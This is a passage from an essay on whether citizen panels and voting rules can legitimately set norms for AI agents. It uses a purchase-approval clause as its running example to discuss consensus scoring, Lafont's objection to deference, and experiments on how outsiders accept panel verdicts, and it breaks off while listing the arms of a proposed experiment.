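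### Multiplying agreement across groups

Group-aware consensus, the score that Anthropic and CIP used to select the public's principles in 2023, is an attempt to protect minorities without requiring unanimity. For a statement *s*, the formula is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

with one term for each opinion group. Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Huang and colleagues did not define the groups in advance. They used standard statistical methods to place participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then divided the map into clusters. They found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports, but the proportions are enough for the calculations here.)

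If 95 percent of one group and 77 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.77 = 0.73, just above the cutoff of 0.723, even though nearly a quarter of the second group did not agree. Some of them may have voted "pass / unsure," which lowers the score as much as "disagree" does, though they may have no objection.

The score doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If the larger group is the one with 95 percent agreement, about 89 percent of all participants agree. If it is the one with 77 percent, about 83 percent do, but the score is the same. An extra "agree" from the smaller group therefore raises the score more than one from the larger group, and in the first case more than twice as much.

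The number of groups makes a large difference.

| Groups | Score if 90% of each agree | Agreement each needs to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 97% |

With a cutoff of 0.723, a statement that 90 percent of every group accepts would pass with three groups and fail with four. With only one group, the score is an ordinary percentage. If every participant were a separate group, the score would be 1 when all of them agreed and 0 when anyone didn't, which is close to what public justification requires. The same cutoff may therefore be much stricter in one exercise than in another, depending on the number of groups. Organizers could avoid this by reporting the agreement in the least favorable group, which is 77 percent in the first example.

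No statement in the 2023 exercise had complete agreement, and the highest score was 0.96. Huang and colleagues also mention keeping all the statements instead of applying a cutoff, and giving those with higher scores more influence during training. That would suit general principles such as being respectful better than the purchase clause, because an agent that only sometimes asks would be hard to rely on.

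### Three voting rules on one panel

Suppose a panel of 100 contains opinion groups of 70 and 30 members, who vote separately on three versions of the clause.

| The agent asks before… | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Total | Score | Majority | 80% rule | Score of 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| purchases above the user's limit | 68 | 30 | 98 | 0.97 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| purchases above $50 | 70 | 12 | 82 | 0.40 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
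| every purchase | 42 | 18 | 60 | 0.36 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Most of the smaller group rejects the $50 version, so the cross-group rule catches a problem that the 80 percent rule misses. The cross-group rule would still miss a problem that affects only a few people in each group.

None of the three rules identifies the eligible set. The two people who voted against the user's limit may be unable to use the settings menu and may prefer no rule to one they can't adjust. If so, the version with 98 votes is outside the set. A version with 60 votes could be inside it if all 40 opponents merely wanted something better. In a sensible procedure, the organizers would first look for people who consider a version worse than no rule and examine their reasons. The panel would then choose by majority among the remaining versions, with the cross-group score as a warning that one side had been heavily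 outvoted.

### Letting users choose

A developer can also reduce what it has to justify to everyone by offering settings instead of hard rules. Many public reason theorists accept a presumption in favor of liberty, which the philosopher Stanley Benn expressed by placing the burden of justification "on the interferer, not on the person interfered with". A setting that users can change interferes less than a hard rule. Suppose 60 percent of users want approval for every purchase, 25 percent want it above a limit and 15 percent never want it. A hard rule requiring approval for every purchase would go against the wishes of 40 percent. If it were a default instead and half of those users changed it, 20 percent would still have a setting they did not want.

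The other half might keep the default because they never found the menu or thought changing it was too much trouble. Ganghof cites research showing that people often oppose a change even when they think its consequences would be better. A default is therefore much more than a suggestion, and choosing one also needs some justification, though less than a hard rule does.

The developer could use several defaults, such as requiring approval for new shops but not for repeat prescriptions. It could also set no default and ask every user to choose during setup. The panel would then need to consider only what applies to everyone, such as which choices to offer, how easy it should be to switch, and whether an agent may ever change the setting itself. The medication user and the traveler could probably both accept a setup question, although they would answer it differently.

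Letting users choose also has drawbacks. One more setup question is a small burden, but a hundred would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and someone who struggles with confirmation screens may struggle with a setup screen too. A user's choice also can't justify a rule to other people it affects. If a customer's agent reserves the last item in stock and then waits six hours for approval, the shopkeeper may lose another sale. The panel might limit how long an agent can hold an item while it waits, and the developer would have to justify that limit to shopkeepers as well as to users.

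## Does a panel's verdict give everyone else a reason to accept an AI norm?

Settings cannot remove every disagreement, because some rules have to apply to everyone. Suppose a panel of 100 votes 80 to 20 to make the purchase clause a hard rule, and the concert-goer, who was never invited, hears about it on the news. The 20 dissenters at least took part, but she has to decide whether the opinions of 80 strangers give her any reason to accept the rule.

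### Lafont's argument

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, opposes proposals to let mini-publics make binding decisions. The argument also applies to a developer that asks the public to accept a rule because a panel did. It has roughly six steps:

1. People who impose a rule on others owe them reasons they can accept, so that they can endorse the rule as their own.
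2. Panelists change their opinions because of information and discussion that the rest of the public did not have.
3. After deliberating, the panel therefore no longer mirrors the opinions of the actual public.
4. Panelists who had the same information and discussions still disagree, so an outsider cannot tell which side she would have joined.
5. If she accepts the verdict just because the panel reached it, she defers blindly.
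6. People who defer blindly do not endorse a rule as their own, so the verdict does not justify the rule to them.

Supporters of mini-publics value them as a mirror, because a lottery makes the panel resemble the public, and as a filter, because deliberation turns raw opinion into considered opinion. Lafont argues that these two virtues cannot jointly support a binding verdict. A developer that mainly wants good judgment has no particular reason to mirror the public. It might do better with a panel of specialists, or by excluding people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select a jury. A developer that wants the panel to mirror the public has a different problem, because deliberation changes panelists' opinions, which may then no longer match the public's. Organizers hold panels because informed opinion often differs from the results of an ordinary poll. Lafont therefore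 thinks it would be usurpation for panelists to claim afterward to speak for the people.

Panelists are still ordinary people, who are less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden agendas. But the concert-goer needs to know whether they share her values, and a panel that reflects a divided public will include some people who do and some who don't. In Lafont's example, someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. The concert-goer could read the panel's arguments to see whether the majority reasoned as she would have, but then she would be relying on her own judgment rather than the panel's.

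Lafont calls deference blind when a person has no reason to expect that others will decide as she would if she had the relevant information and thought the matter through. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. A user who knows nothing about payment systems can follow a consumer group without deferring blindly if she shares its priorities. But a user who follows a panel because she thinks it is likely to be right still defers blindly, since its decision may conflict with her values.

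In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) adds that people cannot make a decision their own just by learning that it is probably correct. Suppose a majority favors allowing gene editing of human embryos. Someone who accepts the majority's view without knowing the reasons for it cannot tell whether to conclude that gene editing is harmless or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and each conclusion would require her to revise different beliefs. Similarly, a developer that knows only that the panel approved the purchase clause cannot tell whether the panel would also want an agent to ask before it sends an email or cancels a hotel booking.

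### How blind is the deference?

The claim that outsiders defer blindly seems too strong. Lafont writes that citizens have no more reason to think a panel's majority shares their beliefs and values than its minority does. But if 80 percent of a properly drawn panel ends up on one side, a person who knows nothing else relevant about herself should put the odds that she would have too at about four to one. Lafont grants something similar in reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, who imagined a citizen relying on a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible. Lafont agrees that this citizen would not defer blindly.

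But the concert-goer knows more about herself than that. Suppose 60 panelists favored the clause before deliberating and 55 of them still did afterward, while 25 of the 40 initial opponents changed their minds, for a total of 80 supporters. Because the concert-goer starts as an opponent, the better estimate of her chance of ending up in favor is 25 in 40, or about 63 percent. If most of the 15 who held out also use agents to buy things that sell out quickly, her chance is lower still. A deliberative poll collects the answers needed for such estimates, and organizers could publish them alongside the total. The concert-goer could then make a more informed decision about whether to defer to the panel, though she still couldn't be sure that she would have come to agree with it.

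### What the public would think

James Fishkin agrees that a panel's considered opinions may differ from the actual public's, and regards this as the main reason to hold one. Ordinary polls often give a government people's impressions of headlines, and its usual alternative is to ignore the public. A deliberative poll shows it what the public would think under good conditions. In his example, a 2011 Japanese poll, support for replacing the state pension system with individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 percent once participants had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Somebody has to make a collective decision, and Fishkin thinks it should follow the majority that has thought about the question. Outsiders would not have to follow blindly, because they could easily see why opinion had changed.

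Lafont accepts that a good panel shows what most people would think if they were informed, but denies that these hypothetical opinions may bind the actual public. Theorists of public justification who share Habermas's demand for actual discourse will side with her. For a moderate idealizer such as Vallier, justification depends on what people would accept with better information, so it is no problem that the panel's opinions have moved away from the public's. But even for an idealizer, the Japanese result leaves open whether the decision was justified to the 29 percent who still supported the investment funds.

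Lafont also makes a practical argument, starting from an example of Philip Pettit's. After an offender who received a light sentence commits a horrific crime, politicians may stir up demand for harsher sentencing that would do no good. Pettit would hand sentencing policy to a commission that represents both experts and the people as a whole. Lafont replies that politicians could not easily bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have settled their views on it. Informing a panel while bypassing the public leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. Similarly, if a developer adopted purchase approvals solely because a panel endorsed them, one widely shared story about lost tickets could turn users against a rule whose reasons they had never heard.

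Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which citizens would be paid to attend local versions of a deliberative poll. He now hopes that automated moderators will make this affordable online. If nearly everyone took part, few people would have to defer to a panel. Lafont thinks that even giving power to panels could be highly desirable if combined with such a day. But mass deliberation is hardly practical as a routine way to write AI norms. If 100 million users each spent ten hours on the purchase clause, that one rule would take a billion hours.

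### Panels as trusted informants

Nobody can examine every rule they live under, so people have to trust others about most of them. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed that a panel could be one of the sources they trust, and Warren and Gastil (2015) develop the idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* On their account, trusting someone means judging that the person is competent and has one's interests in view. A patient can make this judgment about a doctor without studying medicine, because licensing bodies vouch for doctors. Citizens have little comparable help with contested political questions, where many of the people who inform them belong to one side. Warren and Gastil think panels could provide that help, and that an assembly on British Columbia's electoral system and citizens' reviews of ballot measures in Oregon appear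 to have done so. People who trust a panel on one question can save their attention for questions on which they trust nobody.

Deferring to a panel works better for facts than for values. If a panel finds that approval requests often go unread for hours, the concert-goer and the traveler can both use the finding, though they may draw different conclusions from it. Lafont's objection concerns people who adopt the recommendation itself. If the panel is divided, its majority cannot share the values of everyone outside it. Such deference can also distort later votes. In Lafont's example, a proposal would have received 65 percent of the vote, but people with no view of their own follow the panel and raise this to 80 percent, which makes opponents look more isolated than they are. A developer that publicized a panel's verdict and then surveyed users could mislead itself in the same way, because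 some of the support it found would come from users repeating the panel's opinion.

André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg defend a more limited kind of trust. As Lafont describes their view, a person may follow a panel without further inquiry when it confirms what she already thought. If it contradicts her opinion, if she is undecided, or if the panel split almost evenly, she should look at other sources and at the panel's arguments. Lafont finds this advice entirely plausible and thinks none of it requires blind deference. On this view, the verdict gives the concert-goer a reason to look into the clause but not yet to accept it. The traveler, who already liked the clause, may follow the verdict without reading further. That seems to ask too little of him, because he is one of the people who want to impose the rule, and he will never hear about the missed medication.

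### Panels with real power

Some political theorists would give panels binding power despite these objections. They deny that deliberation turns panelists into an elite, since anyone can become better informed by taking a class or joining a reading group, and panelists soon go back to living under the rules they made. Panelists can also answer to the public without facing an election. Ancient Athens chose magistrates by lot and made them account for their conduct when they left office. A modern panel could explain its reasons publicly and consult outsiders several times before it votes. These theorists also see a double standard in Lafont's acceptance of courts that strike down laws, because judges are much less representative than a panel.

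Lafont replies that what matters is whether an institution draws citizens into the argument or bypasses them. Someone who loses in court receives a reasoned judgment, which she can use to reopen the debate, whereas the losing side in a secret ballot receives only a number. A panel could write a reasoned judgment too, so this difference does not clearly separate courts from panels, but it does count against a panel that reports only percentages.

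Lafont's point about accountability is harder to answer. Lafont observes that most evidence of panelists behaving responsibly comes from advisory panels, and expects people with real power to behave differently. Lobbyists would have a strong incentive to court a panel that decided how millions of agents spend money, and the public could not vote its members out. Lafont also poses a dilemma for those who would let panels decide matters such as electoral reform, where politicians have a conflict of interest. If the decision need not match what citizens want, a few experts could make it faster and more cheaply. If it must match, the citizens themselves have to become informed, not just a sample of them.

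### Uses that Lafont accepts

Lafont would use panels to prompt public debate rather than settle it. When a panel disagrees with majority opinion, a minority can use the result to challenge the majority. For example, if informed panelists came to favor an exemption for disabled users, a disability group could cite them in a campaign, and opponents could not dismiss the panel's view as self-interest. When a panel and the public agree but policy differs, this suggests that officials are not listening, and they can no longer defend the policy by blaming the public's ignorance. Lafont mentions that 86 percent of Americans supported background checks on gun sales, but the legislature did not pass them.

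Panels can also alert people to decisions about which the public has no opinion. Lafont's examples include gene editing and trade agreements that governments negotiate in secret. Model specifications seem to be another example, because few users know what is in them. A panel might conclude that purchase approvals don't need wide debate, but people ought to discuss whether an agent may report its user to the police.

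### Böker's charge

The political theorist Marit Böker doubts that organizers can produce the critical attitude that such uses require. In *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, Böker argues that authority always needs justifying to the people under it. No single discussion can complete that justification, because legitimacy depends on people's continuing right to demand further reasons. Organizers, however, design mini-publics for particular purposes, such as resolving a dispute or advising on a policy, and a panel can serve an authority's purposes very well. Some panels do turn out to be highly critical, but Böker attributes this to a society's political culture rather than to the panels' design, and holds that organizers cannot engineer a critical attitude.

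The Snohomish County assembly fits this description well, since residents had to insist on discussing data centers. Still, the assembly gave them an official report in which to raise the subject, so the county council received a criticism that its question had not covered. A developer cannot produce such criticism itself, but it can give panel members time to raise it and then publish it. If Böker is right, the developer also cannot treat a panel's approval of the purchase clause as final, even if all 100 members agree.

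### Proof, evidence or arguments

A developer could make three claims about the 80 votes. The strongest is that they prove the clause is justified to everyone. This claim fails if even one of the 20 dissenters has a defeater, or if the panel left out someone who does. A developer who makes it is also asking the concert-goer to accept the rule because the panel did, which Lafont objects to.

The developer could make a more modest claim, that the vote is evidence of what people would accept if they were informed. This claim survives the objections, and Lafont herself allows that a good panel can show what most informed people would think. The strength of the evidence depends on who volunteered and who wrote the briefing, and a person can learn from it only how likely she would be to agree. The concert-goer therefore has a good reason to reconsider her opposition, but if she still objects afterwards,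 the vote gives her little reason to give in.

The developer could also offer the vote as a guide to the panel's arguments, which outsiders can check. Suppose the panel reports that most members who changed their minds did so after learning how often agents misread prices, and that those who held out were worried about time-limited sales. The concert-goer can look up the error rate and weigh it against her own priorities without knowing whether the panel was representative. Ballange (2024) similarly argues that people should trust a panel's recommendations only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and the participants can reasonably justify the outcome to those who did not take part. Complete openness could make panelists guarded, so organizers might publish transcripts without names.

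This third claim is the most defensible, but it gives the developer less than it probably hoped for, because most people will not check the arguments and those who do will decide for themselves. The vote still helps those who check by showing them which arguments to examine first. An argument that changed the minds of 25 out of 40 opponents deserves more of the concert-goer's time than one that changed nobody's.

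### Do a model's rules coerce its users?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether users have any claim to a democratic justification in the first place. If somebody could show which norms are correct, that would justify imposing them. Nobody can, because reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether moral questions have correct answers. Supporters of democratic procedures hope to fill the gap with a political justification. Steingrüber and Baum think their most promising argument is that democratic procedures prevent illegitimate coercion, and that it requires four claims:

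1. A model's norms can coerce the people who use it.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Leaving the norms to experts cannot prevent the illegitimate coercion.

Whether a model's norms coerce its users depends on what alternatives they have. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat herself, faces no more coercion than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if that assistant became the standard way to shop, the company that chose its norms could be coercing her. By this test, the purchase clause does not coerce the concert-goer if she can use a rival's agent. Switching is harder for some people, though. A person with limited use of their hands may find a shopping website even more tiring than the approval screen, and a rival's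 agent won't help if every developer has copied that screen. The shopkeeper cannot switch at all, because his customers choose the agents.

The second claim raises a problem, since people who are so uncertain about values may seem to have no right to be sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that they could be more certain of this than of most other moral claims, which seems reasonable. A developer might also try to justify its rule without consulting the public, by using a method designed for moral uncertainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one that scores each option under several moral views, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is right, and adds up the results. For example, the developer might give a 60 percent probability to a view that puts protection first and 40 percent to one that puts freedom first.

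| Option | Protection view | Freedom view | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | 5 | −10 | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 |
| Default | 3 | 6 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 |

The default wins, even though the view the developer considers more likely favors the hard rule, because the method weighs how much is at stake on each view. But the developer chose the probabilities and the scores, and people who disagree with the result could fairly ask why they should accept those numbers.

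### Who justifies the procedure, and how much can it settle?

Panels raise the same kind of question because, as Rawls told Habermas, even a fair procedure has moral content. Some people who disagree about norms may also reasonably reject the values behind the procedure meant to settle the disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem but do not consider it fatal. A developer could ask people on both sides of the purchase clause to approve the procedure before anyone knows the result. That would give each side some assurance that the other had not rigged it, though it would not satisfy someone who objects to mini-publics altogether. Relying on experts raises the same problem, since whoever appoints them has to justify the choice.

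Even a well-justified procedure may leave too much undecided. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Everyone might accept that an agent should not spend money against its user's wishes, but that norm doesn't settle whether a model should buy the last ticket while its user is asleep. If the developer adds detail, some people will reject it, and the developer again risks coercing them. A panel can recommend a detailed rule, but usually only by a majority. User settings help with choices that mainly affect the user. For other choices, the developer has to fill in the detail and defend it, preferably with considerations that the panel agreed were relevant.

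Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be sufficient alone. They suggest combining the two, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems whose norms are too similar. One option they suggest is to ask the public which reasons matter and then let experts add any that are missing. This would suit a panel that mainly produces arguments. For example, a panelist may be the first to mention medication that an agent reorders at night, and an engineer may know that the agent could recognize a repeat prescription. Their emphasis on competition also matters for the purchase clause. If users could easily choose among agents with different approval rules, the developer would have to justify its own rule to fewer people, though it would still have to justify it to the shopkeeper.

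### When a company convenes the panel

A company that keeps the final decision avoids the charge that its panel takes the public's place, but everyone then has to defer to the company. Users can punish the company only by leaving, and people who deal with other people's AI agents can't even do that. Lafont recommends using panels in ways that rely on already organized groups, such as social movements, to take up the results and press officials to respond. Consumer and disability groups could press a developer in the same way if the developer published the panel's arguments along with the vote.

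A favorable verdict is also weaker evidence when the developer is free to ignore panels. Suppose the public would be evenly divided over the clause after deliberating, and a developer holds five randomly selected panels of 40 people each. There is about a 51 percent chance that at least 60 percent of the people on one or more panels will support the clause. If the developer publicizes only one such panel, outsiders learn almost nothing from it. The developer could avoid this by announcing every panel in advance and promising to publish the results. A developer that earns a commission on each sale is also a special interest, and Ballange says panels can serve as trusted informants only if special interests do not unduly influence the participants.

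The developer could also promise to explain any refusal to follow a panel's recommendation. Lafont mentions, without endorsing it, a rule requiring the US Supreme Court to address panels' recommendations in its reasoning and justify any ruling against them. Under a similar promise, if a panel voted to make the purchase clause a default and the developer kept it as a hard rule, the developer would have to publish its reasons, and users could compare them with the panel's.

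Who can call for a panel also matters. Lafont praises Ronald Van Crombrugge's proposal for citizens' assemblies that citizens can initiate, though the Flemish Parliament voted down a bill on citizens' assemblies. A developer could agree to convene a panel whenever, say, 50,000 users or 500 shopkeepers signed a petition against a clause. This would answer part of Böker's objection, because people with a complaint would choose the question and the developer would have to respond to it.

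## Do people outside the panel accept its verdict?

Whether users accept a panel's verdict is an empirical question, and answering it does not settle whether the verdict is justified to them. The concert-goer might accept the purchase clause because she is tired of arguing, even though she has a good reason to reject it. Another user might reject a clause because he dislikes the company that wrote it, even though he has good reason to accept it. A developer still needs to know how people will react, since users who resent a rule will look for ways around it.

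Political scientists call this "perceived legitimacy" and usually measure it by asking people how fair a decision process was and how willing they are to accept the result. They focus on "losers," the people who wanted a different decision, because winners tend to approve of almost any process.

### Losing with and without a panel

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 people in Ireland, where most voters have heard of citizens' assemblies. Participants first said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. They then read an invented account in which Ireland decided against their preference. The researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly had given advice, which side it took, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

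When parliament decided without a panel, people on the losing side rated the fairness of the process at 4.8 out of 10 and their willingness to accept the decision at 5.6. The table shows how much each change added to these ratings.

| Change | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A panel gave advice, and the final decision followed it | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A panel gave advice, and the final decision went against it | +0.45 | +0.14 (possibly chance) |
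| A referendum made the decision instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

A panel therefore made participants somewhat more willing to accept the decision if the decision followed its advice, but a vote open to everyone had a larger effect. The decision always went against what participants wanted, so the panel had disagreed with them if its advice was followed and agreed with them if it was rejected. Participants changed their minds about basic income equally often in all six versions of the story, which counts against the explanation that some accepted the decision because the panel had persuaded them it was right.

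The panel made a difference only to people with little trust in politicians. If the same holds for companies, a panel would help a developer most with the users who trust the developer least. But people who distrust a company may also distrust a panel it pays for.

Decision-makers often depart from a panel's advice. Germann and colleagues cite the French climate convention, where the government rejected 53 percent of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise modified another 37 percent. They found no sign that overruling a panel a single time made people angrier than never holding one, but a Belgian experiment on transport policy did find this effect. A developer that holds a panel on the purchase clause and then ignores its advice could end up worse off than if it had never held one.

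Other kinds of advice may work as well as a panel. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared citizens' assemblies with five alternatives in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate than no advice did, but experts and written consultations helped more. Advice of any kind improved views of the process most among people whose side had lost, but it did not make them more willing to accept the outcome. A developer that only wanted a better reception for its rule could therefore save money by consulting experts. The case for a panel would have to rest on how it helps justify the rule.

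People also seem to prefer panels to advise rather than decide. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2025) reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which most citizens were very reluctant to give panels binding power. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large panel or a large majority for its recommendations. This is a difficulty for the proposal that a developer should bind itself to a panel's verdict, although people might feel differently about limiting a company's power than about limiting an elected parliament's.

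### When outsiders learn who was on the panel

Panels rarely match the public, for reasons given in the section "Who takes part, and how far do they resemble everyone else?" In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann tested what happens when people find out. The experiment was preregistered (Germann published the hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand) and presented 1,308 people in Ireland with the same basic income proposal. The decision again always went against the participant's view. Some participants read that parliament had decided alone, and others that parliament had followed a panel's advice. The second group read that the panel closely mirrored the population, had too many university graduates, or had too many people who had initially disagreed with the participant.

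| Panel, compared with no panel | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Closely mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many on the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many on the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

An effect of 0.17 here is about 60 percent of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment. A 5-point bias removed about half of the effect or more, and a 20-point bias in opinion removed all of it.

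Five points is a very small bias. If the public is evenly split on the purchase clause, a random panel of 100 will have at least five too many people on one side or the other about 37 percent of the time. Organizers could prevent this with a quota on opinions about the clause, and Germann recommends such quotas. Without one, the developer would often lose support by publishing an honest account of the panel's makeup. Hiding the makeup would preserve that support but would not make the verdict better justified, so a developer should not measure its success by users' acceptance.

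A study of a real assembly found much weaker effects. In 2022, Luxembourg's government asked 60 residents to deliberate on climate policy. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues surveyed 2,250 people while the assembly was still meeting (*Fair Enough?*, 2024). Each respondent read one of six true facts about who was taking part, or none. For example, 40 percent of members had a master's degree, compared with 30 percent of the population, and 43 percent found politics very interesting, compared with 24 percent. Respondents then rated how likely they were to accept the recommendations of a similar assembly. None of the facts made a significant difference to these ratings across the whole sample.

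The facts did matter to some groups. Respondents who had been skeptical or neutral about the assembly became half a point out of 10 more willing to accept its recommendations when they read that its share of Luxembourg nationals exactly matched the population's. Those who had favored the assembly became less willing when they read that it had too few people with little education, or too many who supported the government or put the environment first. The study compared many subgroups and facts, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

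The two studies may differ because Luxembourg's assembly had not yet recommended anything. Respondents did not know whether it would decide against them, so they had less reason to mind who its members were. In Germann's experiment, the panel had already decided against respondents, and in the harshest version it was made up of their opponents. A developer should probably expect a reaction closer to the stronger one in Germann's experiment, because most users will hear about the panel only when the purchase clause interrupts them.

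People do not simply want more members like themselves. In Germann's experiment, graduates were no happier than anyone else with a panel that had too many graduates. In Luxembourg, highly educated respondents became almost a point less willing to accept the assembly's recommendations after learning that it underrepresented people with less education.

Resemblance still matters when people consider who would represent them personally. Kalayci and colleagues showed British respondents pairs of invented assembly members and asked which one would represent them better. Shared politics mattered more than any shared demographic trait, and so did a shared level of concern about climate change when the assembly was on that topic. One respondent "couldn't care less about my representative's background." Asked what else would help, respondents most often mentioned how a member deliberates, such as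 whether they listen. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders who see a panel's members as people like them tend to support its conclusions. For the purchase clause, "like me" might mean someone who also buys tickets that sell out in minutes, which a table of ages and regions would not show.

### Does a verdict change what outsiders think?

The best evidence that outsiders can learn from a panel comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon established in 2009. Before an election, 20 to 24 voters spend four or five days studying a ballot measure. They write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

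*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined experiments on 13 such reviews in Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 respondents. The researchers randomly chose some voters to read the panel's statement, while others read the official guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether claims about the measure were true and said how sure they were. Among those who had read the statement, the share of answers that were both correct and confident was higher by about 10 percentage points for white respondents and about 7 for Hispanic respondents. Asian and Black respondents also gained slightly less than white respondents, but sex, age, education and interest in politics made no clear difference to the gain.

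The researchers could not explain the ethnic gap by differences in prior knowledge or in faith in deliberation. They suggest that minority members may have doubted that such a small panel in a mostly white state had heard their concerns. A user with an unusual need could reasonably have the same doubt about a panel on AI agents.

The gains in these experiments may be less useful in practice than they look. Respondents were shown the statement, whereas a real voter may never open the pamphlet, and the questions covered only facts that appeared in it. The reviews also dealt mostly with technical questions rather than moral ones. Still, the results support using a panel as a source of checkable facts, such as how often agents misread prices.

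Voters can apparently learn from a panel without trusting it much. In Már and Gastil's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, respondents in three states were on average unsure about such panels or inclined to distrust them. People of color trusted the panels more than white respondents did, although Ársælsson and Gastil found that they learned slightly less. The later study, however, measured faith in discussion generally rather than trust in a particular panel.

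A panel's conclusions can also change opinions without teaching anyone about the issue. In the five studies in *Are Voters Influenced by the Results of a Consensus Conference?*, participants learned how a group of citizens had changed its views after deliberating, but received no new information about the policies. Their opinions shifted on several policies. The paper presents this as an inexpensive way to spread the benefits of deliberation. Sean Ingham and Ines Levin ran a related survey experiment on American pensions, *Effects of Deliberative Minipublics on Public Opinion*. Paulis and colleagues count Ingham and Levin's work among the research showing that people view a decision more favorably when they know it came from a deliberative process.

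The shifts in opinion give some support to Lafont's worry about deference. If support for the purchase clause rose after a developer announced the 80 votes, some of the new supporters might only be repeating the panel's opinion.

### Panels and later popular votes

In a few places, the whole public has voted on a question after a panel did.

| Vote | Panel | Public in favor | Change of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
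| British Columbia, electoral reform, 2005 | 146 to 7 in favor | 57.7% | None to the proposal |
| British Columbia, second vote, 2009 | The same panel | 39.1% | The ballot named the existing system as the alternative |
| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 87% against keeping the ban unchanged, 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66.4% | The government drafted a short clause letting parliament legislate |
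| Ireland, family, 2024 | In favor | 32.3% | "Durable relationships" added |
| Ireland, care, 2024 | In favor | 26.1% | A duty to take "reasonable measures" became a duty to "strive" |

British Columbia's citizens' assembly proposed electing the provincial legislature by the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. A majority of voters supported the proposal in a 2005 referendum, but it failed because the government required 60 percent. Public support was also far lower than support in the assembly, which had been nearly unanimous. The 2005 ballot asked whether to adopt the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly," while a second ballot in 2009 asked voters to choose between it and the existing system. The new wording may have lost the proposal some votes, but nobody can tell how many, because four years had passed and the government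 had paid for campaigns on both sides.

The Irish abortion vote is the usual example of a panel anticipating the public. Sixty-four percent of the panel's members supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66 percent of voters later removed the constitutional ban. However, the voters were asked a different question. Their text said only that "provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy," although the government had published an outline of the law it planned to pass. The similar percentages also do not show that the panel influenced anyone, since many people may already have held this view.

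In 2024, the Irish public rejected two constitutional changes that came from an assembly on gender equality. The assembly wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage, and to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's version extended protection to families founded on "other durable relationships," a phrase that critics found too vague. Its care clause committed the state to "strive to support" care within families and left out the wider community. Some disability campaigners opposed the clause because they thought it promised too little. The public never voted on the assembly's own recommendations, so the result does not show whether voters would have accepted them.

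A developer who edits a panel's clause runs the same risk. If the panel votes for "ask above a sum the user has chosen" and the developer publishes "ask when appropriate," the 80 votes don't show support for the published rule. The developer could print both versions side by side or ask the panel to vote again on the final text.

### An experiment with an AI panel

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether people outside a panel accept its verdict on AI norms after seeing it. In one of the nearest studies, Klingefjord and colleagues compiled people's values into a moral graph and asked participants how legitimate they found the process. They did not ask whether the right group had been consulted, or what the public thought of a model trained on the results.

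*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the display found decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better, even though every decision went against what they wanted. But the decisions were about public policy rather than AI norms, and the people who shared their experiences were not a deliberating panel.

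A developer could fill the gap by holding a real panel on a dozen clauses and announcing in advance that it will publish every result. It would then survey users and, separately, people such as shopkeepers who deal with other people's agents. Respondents would first say what they think of each clause. They would then read, at random, one of several true accounts of how the developer reached its decision:

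1. The developer adopted the clause, with no mention of advice.
2. The developer adopted it, and experts had recommended it.
3. The developer adopted it, and the panel had backed it by a stated vote.
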